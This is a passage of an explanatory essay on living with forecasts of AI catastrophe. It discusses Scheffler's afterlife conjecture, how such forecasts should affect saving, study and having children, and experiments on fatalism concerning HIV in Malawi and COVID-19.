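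Despair can be self-deceiving too. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes a personal temptation to raise one's p(doom), because a certain disaster can be easier to bear than an uncertain one and bad news hurts less when you already expect the worst. The American philosopher William James asked why being fooled by hope should be so much worse than being fooled by fear. Here, being fooled by fear could easily be worse, since a person who wrongly thinks survival is impossible may throw away a real chance of it.

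### A patient with a 5% chance

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares expecting an AI catastrophe to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everybody has the illness. Suppose Helen has cancer, and her doctors give her a 5% chance of recovery with a harsh treatment and none without it. She will probably die, and it makes sense for her to be frightened and to write her will. She can also take the treatment and hope. Her hope is reasonable because she has the odds right and because hoping helps her through the treatment she has chosen. Bovens would add that hope can be worth having even when it achieves nothing, since imagining a good outcome is pleasant in itself, and thinking about how other people's lives might go well is part of loving them. Helen would be making a mistake if she treated 5% as 50% and, for example, refused to choose a guardian for her son.

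Helen could also reasonably refuse the treatment. If it would ruin most of the months she is likely to have left, she has good reason to stop pursuing a cure, and she would not be wrong to despair of one. She could still hope for other things, such as a peaceful summer with her son. The French philosopher Gabriel Marcel wrote about an invalid who realises that "everything is not necessarily lost if there is no cure". With a 5% chance of recovery, Helen would be wrong to think it impossible or likely, but she could reasonably pursue it or let it go.

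A person who gives humanity a 5% chance resembles Helen in some ways but has much worse evidence than she does. Helen's doctors can count how many similar patients recovered, whereas forecasters of AI catastrophe have no base rate.

The danger from AI also differs from Helen's tumour because the people building AI, and the governments that allow it, can change their minds. Anger and negotiation are sensible responses to a danger that people are creating, though it would be silly for Helen to be angry with her tumour or to negotiate with it.

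The freedom to refuse treatment doesn't easily extend to despair about humanity either. Helen's refusal hurts her son a good deal, but the life she gives up on is her own. A minister who decides that humanity is finished, and so drops a treaty that might have saved it, gives up on billions of people who would have wanted the treaty. People with less influence are closer to Helen's position and have more freedom to stop trying.

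Marcel's consolation is also much weaker when the threat is to all of humanity. Helen can hope that her son will grow up and that her friends will remember her. If AI kills everyone, her son dies too and nobody is left to remember either of them, so the comparison with illness understates what people stand to lose.

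## Whether a short future takes the point out of present life and plans

Helen could take comfort in the thought that her son and her friends would outlive her. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that nearly everyone relies on a similar belief, mostly without noticing. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses the title word to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He argues that if we lost confidence in their survival, much of what we do would stop mattering to us. If he is right, believing the gloomier AI forecasts could spoil people's lives even before a catastrophe.

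### Two ways for humanity to end

Scheffler asks you to suppose that you will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Although the asteroid would not shorten your life, he thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent to it, and most people would feel profound dismay.

Part of the dismay would be for friends and relatives who die early. To set this aside, Scheffler borrows a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile and nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. The people still alive will grow old in the normal way, but no one will come after them. James's characters sink into boredom and depression, and the government opens pornography shops to keep them interested in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details, but he expects that people in such a world would lose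 confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to continue them and stop caring about them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

He thinks the following activities depend on later generations:

- Projects that may take a very long time to succeed, or that mostly benefit people in the future. His main example is the search for a cure for cancer, but he includes much of science, political activism and environmental protection.
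- Having and raising children.
- Art and scholarship, which people usually produce with some audience in mind.
- Keeping up a tradition, or working for the future of a nation or community.
- Perhaps even literature, music, nature and good food. We think of these as parts of a good life, and Scheffler suspects that we also think of a life as one link in a chain of generations.

If humanity were soon to end, relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably still matter a good deal. Games are an odd case because their goals never had any importance outside the game. A Monopoly player may badly want a hotel, and the end of humanity can't make that hotel less important than it already was.

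It makes sense for a cancer researcher to quit if she learns that there will soon be no patients. Scheffler points out that the prospect of her own death never put her off, although she knew she might die long before anyone found a cure. He concludes that in one respect the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own, because we can go on valuing things without expecting to survive ourselves, but not without expecting strangers to survive.

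How people would feel is a separate question from whether they would be right to feel that way. Suppose an all-powerful being offers to end people's apathy, either by restoring humanity's future or by giving them a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. Most of us would think the drug a poor substitute, so we seem to assume that our activities need an actual future, not just our belief in one. Scheffler admits that this assumption may be wrong. He is fairly confident that it holds for cancer research, but less so for a historian who abandons his work on Bulgarian military history.

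### Would people get over it?

Scheffler later published the lectures as a book, *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies by four other philosophers. Susan Wolf's is the most optimistic. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she expects the news to be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other. In *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, Gray (2017) also argues that value and meaning might survive both scenarios.

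Wolf and Scheffler disagree about Alvy Singer, a nine-year-old in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*. Alvy stops doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor assures him this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his death. Wolf thinks Alvy would have plenty of time and reason to do his homework even with only eighty years or so left.

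Alvy is a problem for Scheffler because humanity will certainly end one day and hardly anyone minds. Scheffler guesses that we can't fit billions of years into our everyday thinking about what matters, but he concedes that he has no solution, as Lerner (2015) notes in a review also titled *Death and the Afterlife*. If humanity's end in the very distant future doesn't make our activities pointless, then the mere fact that humanity will end can't make them pointless. A better explanation is that some activities, unlike eating a good dinner, need time to achieve their purpose. Cancer research, for example, loses most of its value if there won't be future patients to benefit from it.

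Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, imagines an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. Nobody will photograph it, and it will melt by dawn. Halfway through the work, she learns that humanity has become infertile. Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to decide that the sculpture is now worth less, because the same guests will enjoy it just as much. He also points out that most people choose work that benefits people who are already alive. A dentist in an infertile world, for example, would have patients for the rest of her career. Timmerman thinks people whose projects did lose their value might make up the whole loss by taking up others, although it would still be appropriate to lament the end of humanity.

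Timmerman's argument is persuasive for the dentist but less so for someone who has spent thirty years restoring a forest. She could retrain as a nurse, but she might reasonably feel that nursing didn't replace the work she had lost. Timmerman also assumes that society keeps working. If enough people stopped going to work, even the dentist would struggle to get supplies such as anaesthetic.

Harry Frankfurt thinks that whatever we value for its own sake would keep its value. A painter could be delighted with a marvellous painting even if nobody would be around to admire it for long. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, replies that someone may still think painting is valuable but have no motivation to paint. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write philosophy there. But on the island Frankfurt would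 also be without everyone alive now, as Altshuler recognises. A painter in Scheffler's asteroid scenario could show the public her work for the rest of her life. Frankfurt also suggests that we may want the species to continue only because natural selection gave us that desire. This may be true, but the desire would be no less real, just as parents' love for their children is real even though evolution explains it.

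Seana Shiffrin largely accepts the conjecture but explains it differently. According to a reader's notes on her reply, *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she thinks we would be more dismayed by losing the human practice of valuing anything than by losing particular projects. If so, a violinist could be horrified that nobody will ever care about anything again and still find it worthwhile to rehearse tonight.

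Niko Kolodny's reply is mostly about another of Scheffler's claims, that people who lived for ever couldn't lead lives of value. Notes by the same reader, *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), explain that this makes it puzzling how we can reasonably fear death, if the alternative is no better. According to Lerner, Kolodny also thinks that even immortals would have deadlines, because they could miss a chance that never came again and regret it for ever. This makes a short future look slightly less destructive, since an event like a daughter's first school play happens only once however long humanity lasts.

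Nobody really knows how people would react. Stone, in another review titled *Death and the Afterlife*, objects that no one has ever lived in a world like Scheffler's, so there is no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about it. Lerner adds that Scheffler cites no psychological research, and suspects that many people would turn to religion and hope for a miracle. The novel doesn't quite support Scheffler either. The Philosophers' Magazine's *If there is no afterlife does anything matter* points out that its hero is already numb before the infertility begins and recovers because he falls in love. Scheffler could be right that many people would lose heart, but Wolf and Timmerman make the stronger case about whether they should.

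### When the end is only probable, and includes us

In both of Scheffler's scenarios, the end is certain and you live out your normal life first. An AI catastrophe is uncertain and could cut your life short, and these two differences support opposite conclusions about whether present life and plans keep their point.

Long projects keep most of their expected value when extinction is uncertain. Ruth puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%. If she were a cancer researcher, this risk would lower the expected benefit of her work by at most 19%, since there would still be patients to help in the other 81% of cases. It would give her a reason to change jobs only if she already had an alternative nearly as good. The asteroid, by contrast, would eliminate almost all the benefit.

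Scheffler's conjecture is about people who lose their confidence that humanity will go on, but he doesn't specify how large a risk would have that effect. A small risk evidently doesn't, since he remarks that humanity could come to a sudden end at any time but that he normally takes its survival for granted. Someone with a p(doom) of 95% might feel much as James's characters do. It's unclear at what level of risk between these two the change would come, and it probably differs a lot from person to person.

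When the end is only probable, people can also work to prevent it. Scheffler thinks we depend heavily on humanity's survival and are lucky that it is partly under our control, whereas nobody can survive their own death. He hopes that recognising this dependence will make people more determined to deal with threats such as nuclear weapons and climate change. If he is right about how much we need a future, that is a reason to protect it while there is still a chance.

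The second difference makes things worse. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* considers what would follow if Alvy's physics book had proved that the universe would break apart in six months. He would then seem to have a good reason to ignore his homework, partly because he would die early himself. Altshuler observes that people choose their projects with a rough idea of how long they have left, so learning that death is near can undermine many of them. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in the 2030s therefore has two problems, a short life and no successors. Scheffler compares a future in which our friends outlive us to a party we had to leave early, but if AI kills everyone, our friends won't outlive us.

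Some people may hope that AI systems would carry on in our place. In a footnote, Scheffler considers whether a new species of nonhuman persons would console us if humans disappeared. He thinks it might to some extent, depending on what the species was like and how its history was connected with ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as our own survival. An AI that had learned from human writing would have a history closely connected with ours, but if it had killed us, that would suggest it didn't share our values. According to Lerner, Scheffler also concedes that even human survival might not sustain our values if we expected our successors to be thoroughly depraved.

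### Saving for a retirement that may not come

Soares stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago, according to IBTimes UK, though he still has the account from his time at Google. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he told The Atlantic, in a remark Tangermann quotes in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that he also expects humanity to be gone by the time he would retire, but that forecast doesn't show what he does with his money.

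A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a forecast should change saving. Suppose Leila has one unit of income to divide between her working life and an equally long old age, which she has a chance q of reaching. Her satisfaction from spending rises with the logarithm of the amount, so each extra pound matters less the more she already spends. If she saves a share s, her expected satisfaction is

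ln(1 − s) + q ln(s).

She does best when moving another pound into savings would gain her exactly as much as it cost. This happens when 1/(1 − s) = q/s, which gives

s = q/(1 + q).

The interest rate doesn't affect the answer. A higher rate gives Leila more for each pound she saves, but it also means she needs to save fewer pounds, and with logarithmic satisfaction the two effects cancel out.

Most people also have some income in old age that doesn't come from their savings. If Leila will get a state pension worth a fifth of her working income, and we ignore interest, she should save (q − 0.2)/(1 + q), or nothing if that is negative.

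| Chance of reaching old age | Share saved without a pension | Share saved with the pension |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 38% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% | 0% |

A saving rate of 49% is unrealistic because few people spend half their adult lives in retirement, so the changes are more informative than the levels. If Leila had a 95% chance of reaching old age apart from AI, a p(doom) of 10% would lower that chance to 85.5% and reduce her saving from 49% to 46%. An even chance of catastrophe would cut her saving by about a third. The median estimate among AI researchers is therefore hardly a reason to change a pension plan.

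Without the pension, Leila always saves something, however bleak her forecast, because the logarithm makes an old age with no money infinitely bad. With the pension, she should stop saving once her chance of reaching old age falls to 20%. So saving nothing can be rational, but only for someone who is very pessimistic and has something else to live on.

Soares does still have his old account. Suppose it serves the same purpose as Leila's pension and he won't need the money for thirty years. If each of the next three decades carries a risk of catastrophe above 50%, his chance of reaching retirement is below one in eight, and the model supports his decision. But if superintelligence is a single test, as he and Yudkowsky seem to think, and humanity would be safe after passing it, his chance of retiring could be not far below 50%, and he should be saving up to a fifth of his income.

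The model also leaves out doubt about one's own forecast. If Leila calculates a 10% chance of reaching old age but thinks there is an even chance that the true figure is 95%, she should plan on 52.5%. Without a pension, she should then save 34% of her income instead of 9%.

It also leaves out most of the practical reasons for saving. Savings can pay the rent if Leila loses her job next year, and her employer may add to what she puts in. But she may prefer to spend the money now on reducing the risk. Elon Musk has argued that AI could create so much abundance that people would need savings less. But if AI took most people's jobs and the gains went to company owners, savings could matter more than they do now.

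### Do people's plans follow their expectations?

The economist Joel Slemrod studied whether expecting a catastrophe affected how much people saved during the Cold War. He compared American saving with the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to disaster, and found that people saved less when the clock was closer to midnight. He then found that saving was lower in countries where more people expected a world war. Later, he and the political scientist Bruce Russett found, using survey answers from individual Americans, that people who had become less worried about nuclear war tended to report saving more.

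All three results fit the model, but none shows that fear caused people to save less. The clock moves only every few years, and inflation, taxes and the age of the population also change in that time. Countries where fear of war is more common may differ from calmer ones in other ways. The individual survey is better evidence because it links each person's fear to their own saving, but someone whose life is going well might both worry less and save more. A nuclear war could also destroy people's savings without killing them, so even someone who expects to survive has a reason to save less.

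An experiment in Malawi avoids the first of these problems, because the researchers decided at random which adults aged 45 and over would get information about mortality risks. People in poor countries are often too pessimistic about how long they will live. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* (2020) reports that, a year later, the adults who got the information were less likely to engage in risky sex than those who did not, and they invested more in farming.

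The participants also learned that people with HIV were living longer, which meant a new partner was more likely to be infected. The researchers identify this increase in the perceived danger of sex as a primary reason for the participants' greater caution. Expecting to have a future may have led people to look after themselves better, but that isn't the main explanation for their caution about sex. It may explain their investment in farming, which is therefore better evidence about long-term planning.

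The experiment applies only loosely to AI. Participants learned about the risk of death for themselves and people around them, not about the end of humanity, so the experiment doesn't test Scheffler's conjecture. The researchers could also correct people's pessimism with mortality statistics, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable data. But if expecting to live longer encouraged these people to invest in their farms, a bleak AI forecast could discourage similar investments, including among people whose forecast is wrong.

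### Leaving university

Alice Blair started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left before finishing. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that Blair told Forbes she was worried she might not live to graduate because of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people). She thinks most ways of developing AGI end in human extinction. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety.

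Her decision to leave her degree and work on the danger sooner suggests that she thought the outcome was still open, though it is easy to mistake for despair. She had also gone to the university partly to meet other people interested in AI safety, and was disappointed.

It could still be a mistake, depending on what the degree would add to her work. Suppose a student could work for the next forty years, or study for two more years and then work for thirty-eight. With no risk of catastrophe, the degree is worth finishing if it makes each year of work about 5% more useful. If there is an even chance of catastrophe in every decade, she can expect about 13.5 years of work if she leaves now and 11.7 if she stays, so the degree has to make her work 16% more useful. Many degrees would do that, and an aspiring surgeon would certainly have to stay. This calculation also leaves out any value in the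 two years of study themselves, and Wolf would presumably object that gaining wisdom is worthwhile even if the world is about to end.

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who was active in the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes a different reason for leaving university early. He thought that AGI might be four years away and full automation of the economy five or six, so each year of study shortens an already short career. If a career will last only six years, two years of study have to make the remaining four 50% more productive to make up for the lost time. But this argument is only about careers, and people who had lost their jobs to machines might have more reason to study for its own sake. Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely. A student who can't tell which of them is right would do well to find out before leaving whether her university would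 take her back.

### Having children

Friends and relatives often advise people who worry about AI to carry on with their lives, and in particular not to give up on having children. The simplest argument for this advice is that the risk is probably low. About 1% of Americans die in car crashes and about 1.5% from opioid overdoses, yet hardly anyone decides against having a child for fear of either. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 2% can treat it the same way. This is sensible, but it only works for people who already think the risk is low, and someone who has thought about the question and arrived at 50% needs a different argument.

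Scheffler thinks people would be less likely to want children if they knew the children would die no later than thirty days after them. This isn't obvious, because a woman who has a daughter at thirty and dies at eighty-five would leave a daughter of fifty-five, who could have had a very good life. An AI catastrophe is more frightening because the child could die at six.

On Ruth's figures, a child born today has a 10% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before the age of ten. That is a terrible risk by modern standards, but for most of history a quarter or more of children died before growing up, and few of us think our ancestors were wrong to have them. The comparison isn't perfect, since our ancestors had little reliable contraception and often needed children to support them in old age, but it suggests that a considerable risk of an early death doesn't by itself make a life not worth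 starting.

Much also depends on why someone wants a child. A man who mainly wants grandchildren, or someone to take over the family farm, has reason to be put off by a high p(doom), because these hopes take decades to fulfill. A man who wants to read stories to a four-year-old needs only about five years. If his child died at ten, the stories would still have been worth reading. But he would have to consider what the child might suffer in a catastrophe, and whether he could be a cheerful father while expecting one.

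Waiting for better evidence is reasonable for a couple aged twenty-five, who may know a lot more in five years and could still have children then. For a couple aged thirty-nine, waiting five years may amount to deciding against children. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, they can't reverse that decision the way Leila can start paying into her pension again.

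## How fatalistic beliefs change behaviour: the experiments

People usually take more care when they think a danger is greater. But if they think harm is almost certain, they may take less care, because one more precaution hardly seems to matter. If forecasts of AI catastrophe have this effect, the gloomiest forecasts could discourage work that might prevent a catastrophe. Most experiments on this question concern HIV and COVID-19, so their findings apply to AI only with some adjustment.

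### When more danger makes caution less worthwhile

In the economic model of rational fatalism, people who give up on precautions need not be confused. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, applies the model to HIV. Let x be the chance that a single exposure infects you, and n the number of exposures. You stay healthy only if you are lucky every time, which has probability (1 − x)ⁿ, so your chance of infection is

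1 − (1 − x)ⁿ.

Suppose Daniel learns that someone he has had unprotected sex with four times has HIV. He hasn't been tested and is wondering whether to use a condom the fifth time. A fifth exposure can infect him only if the first four didn't, so if each exposure has a chance x of infecting him, the fifth adds x(1 − x)⁴ to his total chance of infection.

| Risk Daniel attributes to each exposure | Chance he is already infected | Added by a fifth exposure |
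|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 19% | 4.1 points |
| 10% | 34% | 6.6 points |
| 20% | 59% | 8.2 points |
| 40% | 87% | 5.2 points |
| 60% | 97% | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.01 points |

Daniel has more reason to use a condom as his estimate of the risk from each exposure rises to about 20%. Above that he has less reason, and at 90% he has almost none, because he is nearly sure that he already has the virus.

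To find the turning point in general, write u for −ln(1 − x), which rises as x rises. A small increase in the number of exposures then raises the chance of infection at the rate ue^(−nu). This rate grows with u until u = 1/n and shrinks afterwards, so the turning point is at

x = 1 − e^(−1/n).

The turning point is 63% for one exposure and 22% for four. It is 20% in the table because Daniel is considering a whole extra exposure, not a small fraction of one. The real risk of catching HIV from one unprotected act with an infected partner is about 0.1%, so someone would need about a thousand exposures to reach the turning point.

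The exposures can also be ones a person expects in the future. A woman who has never met anyone with HIV may still expect condoms to break, or expect a future husband to refuse to use them. If she thinks each exposure is very likely to infect her, she may conclude that she will catch the virus eventually and that caution today only delays it. The reasoning also applies to protecting other people. If Daniel knew he was infected, he might stop trying to protect his partner because he assumed she had already caught it from him.

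Unlike the Idle Argument, Daniel's reasoning rests on a factual belief that may be false, so telling him the true risk might change his mind, but teaching him logic won't.

### The experiment in Malawi

Southern Malawi was a good place to test this, because HIV was common there and people greatly overestimated how easily it spreads. Nearly half of the people Kerwin interviewed thought that having unprotected sex once with an infected partner was certain to transmit it. Their schooling may have contributed, since the secondary school textbook mentioned the chance of transmission only once, in the story of a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

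In 2012 Kerwin randomly chose 70 villages in the Zomba district and sampled 30 adults under 50 in each. In half the villages, interviewers ended their first visit by telling people that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year. The interviewers completed 1,503 first interviews and found 1,292 of the same people again one to four months later.

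People believed much of what they heard. In the villages that got no information, people put the yearly risk at 91% on average. The information lowered that estimate by 38 percentage points. If everyone reacted to danger in the usual way, those who got the information should have had more sex. On average they did, by about 11%. Kerwin's *People think it’s easy to contract HIV. That’s a good thing, right?* reports that an earlier draft put the average increase at about one extra sex act every six weeks.

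The information had the opposite effect on the tenth of people with the highest initial estimates of the risk, reducing their sexual activity by 49%. The model predicts this response from people who had thought they were doomed and then learned that they probably weren't. They also became about 25 percentage points more likely to report having had an HIV test, presumably because the result no longer seemed certain.

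That tenth included only 112 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Reported sex fell from 1.7 acts a week to 0.9 among those who got the information, and rose from 1.9 to 2.6 among those who did not. Kerwin regards this rise as consistent with fatalism, but some of it may be chance, and it accounts for nearly half of the difference between the two groups.

Kerwin relied on what people told interviewers about their sexual activity in the previous seven days. He couldn't afford medical tests, and only 12 women became pregnant between the interviews, too few to be informative. People in the district do misreport sensitive matters. Other researchers found that they claimed over four times as many HIV tests as official records showed. But misreporting would explain Kerwin's result only if the most frightened people claimed to have less sex after learning it was safer than they thought,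 which seems unlikely if they were trying to please the interviewer.

Interviewers could not find 14% of the original participants again, including a fifth of the men, many of whom had left to look for work. This is probably not a serious problem, because similar proportions dropped out whether or not they had received the information, and the pattern also appears among women alone.

It is unclear whether Kerwin planned to look for this pattern or noticed it afterwards. He registered the trial eight years after the fieldwork (registry entry: Kerwin 2020, *Testing for Fatalism in Responses to HIV Risk Information*), so the registration can't show which. In his favour, he had used the same measures of belief and behaviour in an earlier paper, and the pattern holds if he divides people into five, fifteen or twenty groups instead of ten.

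The results also fit the formula only loosely. For someone with four exposures the turning point should be 22%, but people in Malawi changed direction only when they put the risk of infection from one unprotected act with a randomly chosen attractive local above about 80%. Kerwin suggests that they may use a cruder rule, in which a person is safe below some amount of exposure and certain to be infected above it. When he separated beliefs about how easily the virus spreads from beliefs about how many people have it, the pattern came from beliefs about how many people have it. He thinks this is because so many people gave 100% as the chance of transmission, which left little variation to study.

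Other research supports the basic finding. Kerwin cites work by the economist Erick Gong, who found that risky sex fell by 59% among people who had strongly suspected they had HIV and then learned they didn't. People who learned they did have it had more unprotected sex. *Correcting Pessimistic Mortality Beliefs May Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy, Malawi Study Shows* (Weeks, 2024) describes a trial that corrected people's exaggerated beliefs about their risk of dying, with apparent benefits for vaccination years later.

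Some people take more care once they learn that they aren't doomed. But they were a small minority in Malawi, and most people who heard that the danger was smaller became slightly less careful. If AI forecasts worked the same way, persuading the public that p(doom) was 10% rather than 90% might encourage a few people who had given up and lead many more to relax.

### COVID-19: infectiousness and distancing

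During the COVID-19 pandemic, people often said that everyone would eventually catch the virus, so there was no point in staying at home. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested this reasoning in an online experiment with 3,610 people in Britain and the United States. They randomly assigned participants to see the highest expert estimates of how infectious the virus was, the lowest, or neither. People who came to think the virus was more infectious were less willing to practise social distancing.

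That is what a rational fatalist would do. A supermarket cashier who can't avoid hundreds of customers a day, for example, may feel that skipping a party won't keep her from catching a very infectious disease. But Kerwin's model also predicts that news that a virus is more infectious should make people who thought the risk was small more careful, and discourage only those who already thought it was very high. As Kerwin points out, Akesson and colleagues did not find this difference.

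The average effect may therefore have another cause. Hearing that a virus is highly infectious could make people doubt that distancing works, even for people who haven't yet been exposed. It could also make them expect a longer lockdown, which would seem harder to bear. The experiment did not measure fatalism directly, so it can't separate these explanations.

### COVID-19: a fatalistic message and a hopeful one

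Another experiment tried to change people's fatalism itself. For *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Hayes and Clerk (2021) recruited 1,025 Americans online on 27 March 2020, less than two weeks into the first US national effort to slow the virus. They analysed answers from 851 of them, and most of the people they excluded had failed an attention check.

About a third of the participants read an essay whose author thought that the virus was unstoppable, that nobody would put up with two years of distancing, and that it would be better to let the disease run its course. Another third read an essay whose author thought that distancing had worked in China and South Korea, would allow time for a vaccine and could bring people together. Both essays opened with the same paragraph about an invisible killer. The rest read nothing.

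Compared with people who read nothing, those who read the gloomy essay scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on a fatalism questionnaire, and those who read the hopeful essay scored 0.22 lower. These effects are small, though the essays were short. The hopeful essay also raised support for measures against the virus by 0.21 standard deviations, while the gloomy essay did not change it.

Hayes and Clerk suggest that the gloomy essay made some readers fatalistic, and so less willing to stay at home, while others resented it and became more determined to do so. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. They estimated that increased fatalism reduced support by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.266 to 0.003, which just includes zero. They also found no personality trait that distinguished the two groups of readers.

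The study also reports a very strong correlation of −0.78 between fatalism and support for the measures, but some of this comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. The fatalism questionnaire included the statement that social distancing is not a good way to fight COVID-19, and the study measured support mainly by asking people whether they planned to keep their distance.

People with higher fatalism scores were slightly more depressed. They were also slightly less afraid than other people who reported similar levels of depression, anxiety and insecurity. This makes some sense, because somebody who has stopped trying to control a danger no longer has to watch for it. But neither essay had a detectable overall effect on depression, fear or anxiety. Hayes and Clerk calculated that the gloomy essay raised depression and lowered fear through its effect on fatalism, but each change was about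 0.02 points out of seven. The calculation also assumes that fatalism affects these feelings, when depression could just as easily make people fatalistic.

The hopeful essay, however, made its readers feel more insecure. Hayes and Clerk think it may have made them more vigilant about their health. If so, hope about a danger can make people less comfortable because it gives them something to do.

### Intentions and actions

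Both COVID-19 experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, and staying at home for months is much harder than promising to. In a 2006 review of 47 experiments, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran found that interventions that changed people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by only 0.36. If the same ratio applied to the hopeful essay, it would have changed behaviour by about 0.11 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in any one person.

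Kerwin's experiment is stronger evidence about conduct, because he asked people, months after they got the information, what they had done in the past week. *Risk Perceptions and Private Protective Behaviors* (Bundorf, DeMatteis and colleagues, 2022) found that people substantially overestimated the COVID-19 risks of economic activities, and that their beliefs predicted changes in those activities. But this was a survey, so something else, such as an anxious temperament, could have affected both the beliefs and the behaviour.

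The difference between intention and action is probably larger for AI than for social distancing. A person who supports social distancing can start today, and her neighbours will notice if she doesn't. Someone who tells a researcher she intends to help prevent an AI catastrophe may have no idea how to do it.

### Passivity comes first, control has to be learned

Animals can give up without making the kind of calculation that leads Kerwin's fatalists to do so. In 1967 the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs in a harness. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight received similar shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing, and a third group of eight received no shocks. A day later the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been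 unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape in at least nine of ten trials. Only one of the other sixteen dogs did that badly, and it was from the group that had received no shocks.

Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. They thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference, and had carried this lesson into a new situation where it was false. Later experimenters found similar behaviour in students who had been unable to switch off a loud noise.

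In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman concluded that they had got their explanation of helplessness backwards. Experiments on rats had shown that prolonged shocks activate a region of the brainstem that makes the animal passive without any learning. Rats learn instead that they have control. When a rat discovers that it can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex calms that region, and the rat keeps trying, even in later situations. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats that could stop the shocks still behaved later as though they had had no control.

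If people are similar, someone may be passive about AI because she has never influenced anything so large, even if she hasn't suffered a series of defeats. Helping her succeed at something, such as persuading her union to take a position, would then be more effective than telling her that the outcome is still open.

But reading a forecast is very different from receiving an electric shock. A student who reads that p(doom) is 90% hasn't been through any catastrophes and, unlike a dog, can examine the forecaster's reasoning. The closest parallel to Seligman and Maier's dogs may be a campaigner who has watched ten proposed laws fail. She may not campaign for the eleventh, even if a new government would pass it.

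### Believing that you can do it

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued in 1977 that people's efforts depend heavily on self-efficacy, the belief that they can carry out an action successfully. He distinguished it from the belief that the action would work, which researchers now often call response efficacy. A civil servant, for example, may be sure that rigorous testing would make AI systems safer but doubt that her department could ever hire enough people to do it. More evidence that testing works wouldn't help her much, but a larger budget might.

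Bandura's early evidence came from adults who were terrified of snakes. After treatment, he and his colleagues asked them which increasingly difficult tasks they thought they could do, such as touching a snake or letting one crawl over their laps. Their answers predicted quite accurately what they then managed. Bandura concluded that the best source of self-efficacy is having succeeded at something similar. Watching others succeed also helps, but encouragement alone helps less.

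For problems that nobody can solve alone, Bandura added collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed together. The dental nurse in Leeds could have little faith in her own influence but a lot of faith in an international movement's influence. Whether she joins may then depend on whether she thinks the movement needs her. These distinctions matter in research on frightening warnings because a warning can raise people's fear without making them confident that they can respond.

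### How researchers measure fatalism

Questionnaires on fatalism measure several different beliefs, so two studies of "fatalism" may have little in common. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* (Bachem, Tsur and colleagues, 2020) used a six-item scale of general belief in destiny, with statements such as "If bad things happen, it is because they were meant to happen". It separately measured whether Swiss and Israeli participants thought they controlled their own health, and whether they felt betrayed by the government and the health system. Someone can feel betrayed by a government without believing in destiny, and much of the gloom about AI is likewise a feeling of betrayal rather than a belief in destiny.

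Nordfjaern, Mehdizadeh and Fallah Zavareh (2021), in *Social Psychology of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, surveyed 370 students in Tehran about hand-washing, masks and other precautions. They divided fatalism into general fatalism (the belief that bad things are meant to happen), belief in luck, and a lack of "internality" (the belief that one's future depends mostly on oneself). General fatalism and belief in luck had almost no correlation with how careful the students said they were (−0.06 and −0.02), while internality had a moderate one (0.29).

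The students' optimism about themselves, compared with people of the same age and sex, correlated more strongly with precautions (0.44) than any of the three parts of fatalism did. This is weak evidence that optimism makes people careful, because Nordfjaern and colleagues measured optimism partly by asking students how cautious they were compared with others, and students who took more precautions would naturally say they were more cautious. Careful students also had good reason to expect fewer infections.

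Hayes and Clerk wrote 16 statements specifically about one person's part in the fight against COVID-19. The average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest that people can feel powerless without giving up:

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Forces that I cannot influence control the spread of COVID-19 | 4.1 |
| There is no effective way to stop it from spreading | 3.0 |
| There is often no point in even trying to stop it | 2.4 |
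| My actions will make a difference in reducing the death toll | 5.4 |

Many participants must have believed that powerful outside forces were at work and still seen a point in trying. A questionnaire that covered only outside forces would have classed some of them as fatalists.

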